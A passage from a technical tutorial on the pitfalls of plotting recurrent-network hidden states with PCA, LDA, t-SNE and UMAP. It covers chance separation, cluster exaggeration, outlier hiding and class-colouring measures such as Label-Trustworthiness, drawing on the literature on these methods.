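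The case of shifted copies is easy to work through with an argument from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every unit responds to one event with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), but unit i responds slightly early, by τ_i. Its activity is then approximately

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z'(t)

where a_i is the strength of its response and z' is the slope of the bump. The slope supplies a second component. As the bump rises and falls, the slope goes from positive to negative, so a plot of one against the other is a closed loop. A reader could take it for a rotation, when all that happened was one event and some spread in timing. In the brain data discussed in that paper, the spread came from pooling neurons recorded in different sessions. The units of an artificial network are recorded together, so there the delays would be real, but the loop would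 still be no evidence of a cycle.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the signature of phantom oscillations as one frequency per component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. The study examined a network trained on properties of atomic nuclei and found that the leading components of the network's vectors for proton number separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness cannot explain this separation, because it alternates with each additional proton.

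Changing the length of the recording can also help distinguish a phantom curve from a real cycle. The phantom curve depends on t/n, so it stretches to fill a recording of any length, while a real cycle keeps its period. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a real cycle in a task where the correct output depended on the last input symbol and on a clock that repeated every 10 steps. In the PCA plot, the hidden states formed two rings, one for each symbol, and the position along a ring gave the time modulo 10. If the recording were twice as long, the hidden states should go round the same rings again.

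Evidence from outside the plot is even better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how transformers develop during training and finds turning points in the curves. The paper warns that PCA can produce such turns from noise, and it interprets the turns it found only because the models' error on unfamiliar tasks also changed direction.

### How LDA uses the labels

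LDA looks for directions in which the class means lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each class. Let m_c be the mean of class c and n_c its number of points. The scatter within and between classes is

S_W = Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (h_i - m_c)(h_i - m_c)^T

S_B = Σ_c n_c (m_c - m)(m_c - m)^T

and LDA maximises the ratio

J(w) = (w^T S_B w) / (w^T S_W w)

If each unit in the three-unit example has added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and z is the label, then the variance along the third unit is 0.25 between classes and 0.01 within them, a ratio of 25. The ratio is close to zero along the other two units, so LDA finds the direction of the third unit, which PCA discarded.

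Most software scales the axes of an LDA plot by the scatter within classes, so distances in the plot do not match distances in the latent space. The two values of z would appear 10 noise widths apart, although in the latent space they are only 1 apart, compared with 6 for the two values of u. With k classes, the class means span at most k - 1 directions, so two classes give a line instead of a plane. With twelve classes, the plot shows at most two of eleven directions, and classes that overlap there may be apart in the others. LDA also cannot find a label whose classes have equal means. For example, the network that stored a distractor and whether the cue matched it placed each cue's states at opposite corners of a square. Both cues then have their mean at the centre, so S_B is zero and LDA finds no direction that separates them.

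### Why LDA can separate meaningless labels

Two classes can be perfectly separated on a line if some weight vector w and offset b make w · h_i + b equal +1 for every point in class A and -1 for every point in class B. Each point contributes one equation in D + 1 unknowns, the D weights and the offset. With up to D + 1 points in general position, meaning that no equation is redundant or contradicts the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. Any 65 such points from a 64-unit network can therefore be perfectly separated. By Cover's theorem, half of all possible labellings are still separable at 130 points.

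The solution also puts all the A points on one value and all the B points on another, so the plot shows a cleaner separation than real data should. Statisticians call this data piling. *Sparse Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis for Partially Labeled Data* (2015) attributes it to chance features of the sample and notes that the resulting classifier does worse on new data. Piling occurs when the denominator of J is zero. *Random Forest Kernel for High-Dimension Low Sample Size Classification* (2023) explains that S_W is singular when there are more dimensions than points, so some directions have no scatter within classes. The usual workarounds are to regularise S_W or to reduce the dimensions first, but reducing them with PCA can discard information about the label, as it would discard z.

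More points weaken the effect only gradually. If the labels are random and the hidden states are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the expected share of variance between the classes along the fitted direction is D / (n - 1). For 64 units and two equally common labels, this gives approximately:

| Independent hidden states | Gap between class means, in standard deviations within a class | States on their own side of the midpoint |
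|---|---|---|
| 65 | unlimited | 100% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 91% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 53% |

Only independent states count, so the earlier case of 10,000 points in 20 tightly clustered episodes belongs above the top row of the table.

*Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of methods for measuring biological shape, splits 100 females at random into two groups, which overlap completely in a PCA plot. According to the review, LDA, which biologists call canonical variate analysis, always separates groups unless the sample is much larger than the number of variables.

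Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They projected the points onto a direction fitted to the labels by a classifier related to the support vector machine, and the two samples looked very well separated. They then shuffled the labels, fitted a new direction and projected the points again. The shuffled groups separated about as well as the original ones, so the original separation was not evidence of a difference. Refitting after each shuffle is essential, because a direction fitted to the real labels would not be expected to separate shuffled ones. The choice of statistic also matters, because a version of the test based on the t-statistic can indicate a difference when the classes have the same mean but different spread.

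### Fitting on some sequences and plotting others

The direct remedy is to compute the LDA directions from one set of sequences and plot only hidden states from another. If the labels are meaningless, their colours then mix, as with the new trials of the forgotten cue. If the colours stay apart, the directions carry information about the label beyond the sequences used to find them. As with probes, each episode must fall entirely within one set, and when the label is constant within an episode, both sets need several episodes of each class. Any other choice guided by the labels, such as which two components to show, should also be made using only the first set.

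LDA is less likely to separate classes by chance when hidden states greatly outnumber hidden units. Muškardin and colleagues used LDA to plot hidden states from a network with hand-set weights, from the same network after adding noise to the weights, and from the noisy network after training. Such a network needs one unit for each transition of the automaton, and the random automata in the study had at most 72 transitions, while a validation set yielded about 10,000 different hidden states. At that ratio, chance alone would produce little separation if the states were independent, but the strings overlap, so the effective number of states is lower. Plotting strings left out of the fit would show whether the separation was due to chance, and would take little extra work.

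## Neighbour embeddings: t-SNE and UMAP

Neighbour embeddings arrange points so that hidden states close together in the latent space mostly stay close together in the plot, though longer distances may be distorted. Unlike PCA and LDA, they have no fixed axes. The two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, often show distinct groups where PCA shows a single cloud. But t-SNE can put wide gaps between clusters that barely differ in the latent space, so the gaps are poor evidence of how strongly a network separates its classes.

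### How t-SNE places the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out the whole procedure. It begins by turning the distances between the hidden states h_1 to h_n into affinities. Seen from point i, the affinity of point j is

p_(j|i) = exp(-|h_i - h_j|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(-|h_i - h_k|² / 2σ_i²)

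The numerator is a Gaussian bell curve centred on h_i, and the denominator makes the affinities from each point add up to 1. Each point has its own width σ_i, which the researcher controls through a setting called perplexity. The perplexity of point i is 2 to the power H_i, where H_i is the entropy of its affinities:

H_i = -Σ_j p_(j|i) log₂ p_(j|i)

A point with equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest has a perplexity of 30. The program adjusts each width σ_i until every point has the perplexity the researcher chose, often 30. The widths are therefore small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.

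Point j may matter more to i than i does to j, so t-SNE averages the two directions:

p_ij = (p_(j|i) + p_(i|j)) / 2n

The plotted points y_1 to y_n have affinities too, but with a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + |y_i - y_j|²)^(-1) / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + |y_k - y_l|²)^(-1)

This curve, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Gaussian exp(-d²/2) falls to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 3, while 1/(1 + d²) falls that far only at about 10. Pairs with low affinity are therefore placed much further apart in the plot, which helps create gaps between clusters.

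Finally, t-SNE moves the plotted points to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ_(i≠j) p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

This objective penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. Suppose two near neighbours have p_ij = 0.001, but the plot puts them so far apart that q_ij = 0.0001. Their term adds 0.0023 to the total. If the two values are swapped, so that a distant pair sits too close together, the term is -0.00023. This second mistake is penalised only because the q_ij must add up to 1, so a larger q_ij for one pair leaves less for the others.

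The program lowers the objective by gradient descent. The gradient for point i is

4 Σ_j (p_ij - q_ij)(y_i - y_j) / (1 + |y_i - y_j|²)

Two points attract each other when p_ij exceeds q_ij and repel when p_ij is smaller. During an initial phase called early exaggeration, the program multiplies the attraction by a constant, usually 12, which pulls groups of neighbours together before repulsion spreads them out. Many programs start from random positions, and because the objective has many local minima, different starts can produce different plots.

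### How UMAP differs

UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The weight of the link from i to j is

w_(j|i) = exp(-(d_ij - ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d_ij is the distance between the two hidden states and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σ_i so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ k, and merges the two directions by the rule w = a + b - ab. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes the theory behind this graph, which comes from topology, and the objective, which is a cross-entropy:

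Σ w log(w / v) + (1 - w) log((1 - w) / (1 - v))

Here v is the weight of the same pair in the plot, given by a heavy-tailed curve similar to the one in t-SNE. The second term directly penalises pairs that are close together in the plot but not linked in the graph. The min_dist setting controls how close together linked points can be.

UMAP runs faster than t-SNE on large datasets because it does not have to normalise over all pairs of points and estimates the repulsion from a random sample of them. It also arguably keeps more of the global structure, according to *Neural manifold analysis*. This may be partly because UMAP usually computes its starting layout from the graph instead of drawing it at random. *qSNE*, a paper on a faster t-SNE program, treats the two methods as very similar and attributes their differences to settings and approximations.

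### Axes, cluster sizes and gaps

The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning. The affinities q_ij depend only on distances between plotted points, so rotating or reflecting the plot leaves the objective unchanged. t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new hidden state, so the plot can't be checked on new sequences the way an LDA plot can. UMAP software can add new points to an existing plot, but their positions can be misleading. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) added uniformly distributed points to a UMAP fitted on biological data, and the new points took on a structure like that of the biological data.

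Cluster size in the plot does not reliably show spread in the latent space. Suppose one cluster is an exact copy of another, magnified ten times, and the two lie far apart. The program gives every point in the larger copy a σ_i ten times as large, so the factors of ten cancel and the affinities inside the two clusters are identical. The objective then does not favour drawing one larger than the other. If a network's hidden states vary far more in one phase of a task than in another, the plot can hide the difference. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density information as a known fault of both methods, along with exaggerated differences between clusters and paths that do not exist.

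Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. With σ_i equal to 1, the Gaussian weight of a point 10 units away is e^(-50), and that of a point 100 units away is e^(-5000). Both are practically zero, so whether a cluster is nearby or remote makes almost no difference to the objective, and the arrangement of clusters depends largely on the points' starting positions. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites several warnings against interpreting distances between clusters and provides a way to flag points with doubtful positions.

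*Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a 2019 tutorial, warns that even the number of clusters can change strongly with perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, a group of five hidden states is too small to fill each point's neighbourhood, so t-SNE must also assign some affinity to points outside the group. Long episodes cause the opposite problem. If an agent's hidden state changes slowly over 500 steps, the 30 nearest neighbours of a state may all be adjacent steps of the same episode. The affinities then contain almost no information about how the episodes relate to one another, and t-SNE may draw each episode as a separate strand.

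### Well-separated clusters do appear

Li and Mossel illustrate a strength of t-SNE, using ten clusters of 100 points whose centres are all equally far apart. The centres span nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out seven of them and clusters overlap, whereas t-SNE shows ten separate groups. A recurrent network that had learned a ten-state automaton might produce similar clusters of hidden states.

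Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that during t-SNE's early exaggeration phase, the plotted clusters shrink exponentially fast, down to a size that depends on how well separated the original clusters were. They gave only a heuristic argument that the clusters also stay apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that spherical, well-separated clusters are apart when that phase ends. For Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the required distance between centres grows only as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

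Li and Mossel point out that both proofs assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, not the constant 12 that programs use, and that neither covers the many steps after the exaggeration phase. Yang and colleagues (2021), cited by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Those datasets did not meet the separation condition that Arora and colleagues assume.

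The guarantee also goes only from clustered hidden states to a clustered plot. A researcher who sees a clustered plot wants to infer the reverse, that the hidden states are clustered, and neither proof supports that inference.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

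s = (b - a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. Suppose there are two clusters, with every distance within a cluster equal to 1 and every distance between clusters equal to 3. Then

s = (3 - 1) / 3 = 0.67

Now add 100 to every squared distance. The distances within clusters become √101 = 10.05 and those between clusters become √109 = 10.44, so

s = (10.44 - 10.05) / 10.44 = 0.04

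t-SNE can produce the same plots from both datasets, even though by this measure the clusters have almost disappeared in the second. In the formula for p_(j|i), adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(-100 / 2σ_i²), which cancels. For any given σ_i, the affinities are therefore unchanged, so the program chooses the same σ_i as before. The rest of the algorithm then has identical input.

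Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there is an "impostor" dataset with a score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, at any perplexity. They also construct a plot with a perfect score of 1 and show that, for every score between 0 and 1, t-SNE could produce this plot from some dataset with that score.

If h_j is closer to h_i than h_k is, it remains closer after the shift, because adding a constant and taking a square root both preserve order. An impostor's clusters are therefore still real in the sense that each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster. But the plot cannot show whether points in other clusters are three times as far away as those neighbours or only 4 per cent further.

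Bergam and colleagues showed this on a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers derived from its gene activity. Their impostor had far weaker clusters, as its silhouette score and a map of all pairwise distances showed, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's. Its UMAP plot also looked much the same, except that the clusters had moved. Reducing the data with PCA first, a common step before t-SNE, breaks the exact equality, but in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, datasets of very different cluster strength still gave similar plots.

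How much of this applies to a recurrent network depends on the number of dimensions. An exact impostor for n points can need n - 1 dimensions, and 10,000 hidden states in a 64-dimensional latent space cannot all be nearly the same distance apart. Independent noise with variance s² on each of D units adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance. If D is 5,000 and the noise adds about 100, the amount varies between pairs by only about 2, which is small compared with the difference of 8 between squared distances of 1 and 9. t-SNE then largely ignores the noise, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge can be useful. If D is 64 and the noise still adds about 100 on average, the amount varies between pairs by about 18, which scrambles the order of the neighbours. Exaggeration through a constant shift is therefore a greater danger for wide networks than for small ones.

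### Small changes, one added point and hidden outliers

t-SNE can also produce very different plots from nearly identical inputs. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 points that were all at distance 1 from each other, then changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. With suitably chosen changes, the plots differed strikingly. In theory, any plot that t-SNE can produce from any dataset can also come from a set of points that are almost equally far apart. This happens because t-SNE narrows σ_i until each point has the number of neighbours set by the perplexity, even if those neighbours are only slightly closer than the other points.

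A single added point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the plot showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the mean is roughly half its squared distance to another point, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received much of their affinity. PCA showed the clusters with or without the added point. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters.

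In a recurrent network, the initial hidden state h_0 could play this role. Most programs set it to zero, so it lies near the mean of the later states if they scatter evenly around zero. The effect should be weaker in 64 dimensions than in 2,000, but leaving h_0 out of the plot does no harm.

Outliers in the data tend to disappear in a t-SNE plot. The affinities p_(j|i) from each point add up to 1 even if all the other points are very far away, so an outlier always has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues define an outlier's severity as the width of the empty strip between it and the remaining points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). For large datasets, they prove that no finished t-SNE plot can show a severity much above 3.27, even if the true value is in the thousands. In practice they rarely saw more than 0.2.

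In a test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together. A t-SNE plot could similarly place a hidden state that has drifted far outside its usual range among ordinary ones. Such drift might happen, for example, when the agent meets a situation absent from training. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does.

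### How much neighbourhood structure fits on a page

These failures belong to particular algorithms, but *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines what any method could achieve. It represents a dataset as a graph, with a line between each pair of neighbours. A layout preserves the graph at tolerance α if, for some distance r, all neighbours lie closer than r and all other pairs lie at least αr apart. At α = 1 a reader could recover the graph exactly from the layout, while a smaller α allows some overlap between the distances of neighbours and those of other pairs.

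For all but a vanishing fraction of graphs with n points, the number of dimensions must be at least

(ln n - 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α))

which grows with log n. The proof is a packing argument. In a typical graph, any two points are neighbours or share a neighbour, so the whole layout has to fit within a distance of 2r. The graph also contains few large groups in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so many points have to keep their distance from each other inside that small space. A plane soon runs out of room. Even graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours usually need almost as many dimensions.

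The constants matter as much as the growth rate. Dimension here means doubling dimension, which is based on how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball, and a plane has a value of 3. At α = 0.5, the formula exceeds 3 only when n is above 67 million, so the formula alone does not rule out a faithful plot of 10,000 hidden states at that tolerance. For exact recovery (α = 1) in ordinary Euclidean layouts, however, Snoeck and colleagues prove that most graphs need at least n/15 - 1/4 dimensions, which rules out a plane for most graphs with more than about 50 points.

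"Most graphs" means most of all possible graphs, and a trained network's neighbourhood graph is not a random draw from these. Recurrent networks can produce some of the graphs that are easy to embed. In the five tight groups of the Tiger task, with a suitable cut-off, every state is a neighbour of all the others in its group and of no state outside it, so even a line can preserve the graph. A network that tracks an angle can give a cycle, and one that tracks a single quantity can give a path, both of which fit in a plane. If the network tracks five independent continuous quantities, a plane cannot preserve all of its neighbourhoods. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how their bounds apply to data that lie on smooth low-dimensional surfaces, which is probably the most relevant case for hidden states.

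Clusters do not generally remove the problem. In a random model with denser links inside clusters than between them, the required dimension still grows with log n unless nearly every pair within a cluster is linked. This result is consistent with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, because a plot can separate the clusters while scrambling the neighbours inside each one.

Li and Mossel sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a sphere in 20 dimensions, keeping only points from two opposite caps. t-SNE plotted the caps as two separate clusters, but when they coloured the points by a second coordinate, the colours inside each cluster were mixed. With points from complete spheres, t-SNE preserved local structure well when the sphere was in two dimensions, noticeably worse in five, and worse still in 20.

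Li and Mossel's theorem shows that, in the limit, the t-SNE objective for random points on a sphere of very high dimension is best minimised by putting nearly all the points in one tiny ball. The points are almost equally far apart on the sphere, and a plane cannot hold many equidistant points, so the best available layout places them all close together. The theorem assumes one fixed σ for every point, whereas perplexity lets σ_i shrink until tiny differences in distance matter, which is why Bergam and colleagues could get such varied plots from similar data. The theorem also concerns the global minimum, while real runs stop at a local one. Li and Mossel suggest that a good t-SNE plot may sometimes depend more on where the optimisation stops than on the objective itself.

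### The dispute over single-cell plots

The debate over these methods is sharpest in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and routinely plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. At 0.7, the sets share about 14 of their 30 cells. The plots also distorted which cell types were close to each other, and the closeness rankings in the plots had correlations of at most 0.4 with those in the original data.

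Chari and Pachter give an example that resembles the comparisons of methods in meta-reinforcement learning papers. Two programs for merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but the UMAP plots showed thorough mixing for one and almost none for the other, so anyone judging by the plots would have thought one program was clearly better. Chari and Pachter conclude that such plots are "counter-productive" even for exploring data. To make the point, they built a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant, which preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

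Lause, Berens and Kobak (*The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures behind it, which only test distances. They checked how often a point's ten nearest neighbours in the plot belonged to its own cell type, and used those neighbours to predict the type. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62 per cent for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. Earlier researchers had derived the cell types by clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusion.

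The two groups largely agree that the plots lose neighbours. Lause and colleagues found that the plots kept 15 to 40 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the points that replaced the lost neighbours came from the same region of the original space, and in a class of a thousand cells the 200th nearest neighbour usually has the same type as the fifth. Both groups also advise against using the plotted positions for further calculations.

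When a plot of hidden states shows patches of a single colour, this evidence gives some support to the claim that a state's neighbours share its label. It doesn't support claims about how strongly the labels are separated. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in very high dimensions are uninformative and perhaps not worth preserving. That may be right for a biologist looking for cell types, but the claim that a training method pushes tasks further apart depends on distances in the latent space, which the plot inflates.

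de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, side with the defenders, and their 21 authors include both Kobak and Leland McInnes, who led the development of UMAP. They compare the plots to microscopes, as tools for noticing things nobody was looking for, such as duplicated samples or wrong labels. Researchers should then test whatever they notice by other means.

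*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of the plots, in 65 per cent of the papers, was to compare several clusters. Researchers often interpreted distances between clusters even though the methods they used do not preserve them. Some labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" as if they were measurements, and one paper defined four clusters by the quadrants of the plot. Many treated separate colours as informal confirmation that the data could distinguish the classes. Cashman and colleagues suggest testing this by training a classifier on all the dimensions, which for hidden states means a probe.

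The survey left out computer science, so it does not measure how common these errors are in work on recurrent networks. But comparing how tightly two methods' tasks cluster in a t-SNE plot is the same kind of informal test.

### Seeds, settings and starting positions

A single plot does not show how much of its layout is due to chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows an example where one UMAP run placed points of one class among those of another, while a second run with the same default settings did not. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compared up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets. It aligned the plots by shifting, rotating and scaling them, then measured how much they still differed. The plots were nearly identical across runs for some datasets but varied a great deal for others. For one dataset of circles in three dimensions,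 the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

Running several seeds is therefore the minimum, but a pattern that appears in all of them can still be noise. The same study found that UMAP plots of a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud were extremely stable, even though their dense and sparse areas were only sampling noise. To expose such patterns, it recommends adding a little noise to the data or leaving out some points before each run, then taking each point's median position across runs. Noise of 1 to 5 per cent reduced the false structure with little loss on the usual quality measures. When leaving out points, it makes sense to remove whole episodes instead of scattered time steps, as with probes.

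Starting t-SNE from the first two principal components makes runs easier to reproduce and gives the arrangement of clusters some basis in the data. However, the layout also inherits PCA's limitations, and if runs agree only because they started from the same positions, their agreement is not evidence that the layout is reliable. Repeating t-SNE from a few random starts shows which features depend on the starting positions.

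Perplexity should also be varied, from a few neighbours up to about the size of the smallest group of interest. A cluster that appears at only one value is suspect. Researchers should choose the settings without looking at the colours, because publishing the cleanest of twenty plots made at different perplexities is as misleading as picking the best-looking pair of principal components. LDA has a formula for how much separation to expect by chance, but these methods do not. When a paper compares two networks, it should use the same number of points and the same settings for both, without extra tuning for either.

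Cashman and colleagues found that papers usually named their software but left out optional settings such as perplexity. Readers need to know the perplexity or number of neighbours, min_dist for UMAP, the starting positions, the seeds, the number of steps and any PCA applied beforehand. It also helps to plot random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, using the same procedure. Because a Gaussian has no clusters, any islands in this second plot come from the method and chance variation in the sample.

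## Colouring by class and the effect of unequal class sizes

In a PCA, t-SNE or UMAP plot, colour adds information that the positions do not contain. A network can learn a task perfectly without forming one cluster per class in its latent space. Readers usually conclude that both the network and the projection are sound when each colour fills its own patch, which assumes that each class does form one cluster. How separated the colours look also depends on the number of points in each class and the order in which the software draws them.

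### Position and colour

People group nearby objects without effort, and Aupetit (2017), in *Reflections on Dimensionality Reduction for Visual Analytics*, counts this among the main strengths of projections. People also group objects of the same colour. A single blue point in an orange patch is easy to spot when the groupings by position and colour agree, but finding an unusual point takes effort when the two groupings conflict.

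A point whose colour differs from that of its neighbours has at least three possible explanations. The projection may have put it among states that are far from it in the latent space, an indexing mistake may have given it the wrong label, or the network may have encoded its situation wrongly at that step. *KG-Neighbor* (2026), a paper on labelled datasets, warns that a mismatch between an item's class and the majority class around it does not show which is correct, and settles each case by examining the item itself. For a hidden state, the equivalent is to replay the sequence and look at the network's output.

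Aupetit distinguishes two errors of position. False neighbours are close in the plot but not in the original space, as Madagascar and New York might be if a globe were squashed flat. Missed neighbours are close in the original space but not in the plot, like Alaska and Siberia at opposite edges of a world map. Software can mark both errors on the plot. If two colours overlap in a region with no false neighbours, the classes also overlap in the original space. If the points beside a gap between two colours have no missed neighbours, the gap also exists in the original space.

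### Classes are not clusters

In *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques* (2014), Michaël Aupetit criticised the use of class colours to evaluate projections. Researchers who propose a new projection often show that it separates the classes of a labelled dataset, and call on the reader "as a witness" to its quality. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues explain the flaw in *Classes are not Clusters* (2023). If two classes overlap in the original data, a plot that pulls them apart looks better than a faithful plot that shows the overlap. In a preliminary experiment on such data, the usual scores favoured the methods that separate classes most over those that aim to preserve the original structure.

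Even in networks that work well, one class can form several clusters, and several classes can share one cluster. For example, the network that stored a distractor and whether the cue matched it put each cue at two opposite corners of a square. In the Tiger task, the states of an ideal agent that has no evidence either way form one tight group, half of it red and half blue.

*A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a dataset in which the "abnormal" class appears as two dense regions under t-SNE, and concludes that the class cannot be a single cluster in the original space. The t-SNE plot alone would not justify this conclusion, since t-SNE can split a cluster. A PCA view shows the class as one large dense region and two smaller ones, and this is better evidence because a linear projection cannot create a gap.

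Aupetit proposed checking which classes are separable in the original space, then merging those that overlap or keeping only one of them. Jeon and colleagues object that separable classes can still lie side by side with no gap between them. They instead measure how much the projection changes the arrangement of the classes, whatever that arrangement is.

### Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity

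The method takes every pair of classes, i and j, and scores how well the two are separated, from 0 to 1, once in the latent space (M_ij) and once in the plot (P_ij). It then averages the losses and the gains separately over all pairs:

Label-Trustworthiness = 1 - average of max(0, M_ij - P_ij)

Label-Continuity = 1 - average of max(0, P_ij - M_ij)

Here is an example with three classes:

| Pair | Latent space | Plot | Loss | Gain |
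|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The average loss is 0.1 and the average gain is 0.17, so Label-Trustworthiness is 0.90 and Label-Continuity is 0.83. A researcher who offers a separated plot as evidence should report Label-Continuity, because it falls when the plot exaggerates the separation. The individual pairs also matter, because most of the exaggeration in this example is between B and C, which are barely separated in the latent space.

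Jeon and colleagues tested the measures in six experiments. In three, they kept the original data fixed and degraded the plot, for example by moving a growing share of its points to random positions or by sliding six separate discs over one another. Label-Trustworthiness fell, while Label-Continuity stayed level or rose slightly. In the other three, they kept the plot fixed and degraded the original data, so that the plot showed a separation that no longer existed in the data. Label-Continuity then fell, while Label-Trustworthiness stayed level.

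The definitions nearly guarantee these results, but the comparison with older scores is still informative. A silhouette score computed from the plot stayed the same when the original data deteriorated, because the plot had not changed. A silhouette score for plotted hidden states therefore measures only how cleanly the classes separate in the plot.

The researchers also ran t-SNE on 94 labelled datasets at perplexities from 1 to 1,024. t-SNE exaggerated the separation of classes at intermediate perplexities and understated it at very low or high ones. Overlap between classes in the plots was more reliable than the distance between them. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, pullovers, coats and shirts overlap in the original data, and they overlapped at every perplexity plotted. Trousers and dresses overlap only slightly in the original data, and the gap between them in the plot depended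 mainly on perplexity.

The result depends on how one scores the separation between two classes. One option is distance consistency, the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of the other, rescaled so that 50 per cent gives 0 and 100 per cent gives 1. Because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions, Jeon and colleagues require a score that stays the same when all distances are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them. The silhouette score does not meet this requirement.

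However, the requirement also prevents the measures from detecting one kind of exaggeration. In the earlier example, where strong and weak clusters had the same t-SNE plots, each dataset had only two distances, one within clusters and one between them. Rescaling the strong clusters' distances and adding a constant therefore gives the weak clusters' distances, so a score that meets the requirement would be the same for both datasets. Even when Label-Continuity is high, t-SNE may have turned a 4 per cent difference in distance into a wide gap.

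### Losing clusters in the graph or in the drawing

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* measures how well the class labels match the weighted neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing a plot. The precision of a point is the share of its link weight that goes to points of its own class. Recall measures how well the class is connected. In its lenient form, a point has a recall of 1 if it can reach every other member of its class through links between members. In its strict form, the point must link directly to each of them.

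On three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 gave perfect precision but very low recall, and the plot split each class into many fragments. Lenient recall reached 1 at a perplexity of 5, and strict recall reached 1 at 68. At a perplexity of 149, precision had fallen to 0.37, so most of the link weight joined points from different classes.

A plot can be expected to show a class as one cluster only if the graph holds that class together. If the graph does so but the plot splits the class, the split comes from the drawing. This explains why the two UMAP runs on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from brain scans, in eight classes, differed on whether one class cut through another. The class that appeared split had very high recall, so the drawing caused the split. Some of its points also had links to the other class, so the two classes really were close.

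A second dataset contains 735 recordings of people performing six activities. UMAP's graph mixed three of the activities together and two others together, which left about three clusters for six labels. The graph had never separated the six activities, so someone who expected six patches would have been wrong to blame UMAP's layout and might have spent days adjusting it.

Low precision does not show that a hidden state lacks information about the label, since a linear probe can recover the label even when neighbourhoods contain several classes. The paper also uses the labels to choose a perplexity, which is useful for exploring data but makes the plot weaker evidence.

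### Rare classes in the projection

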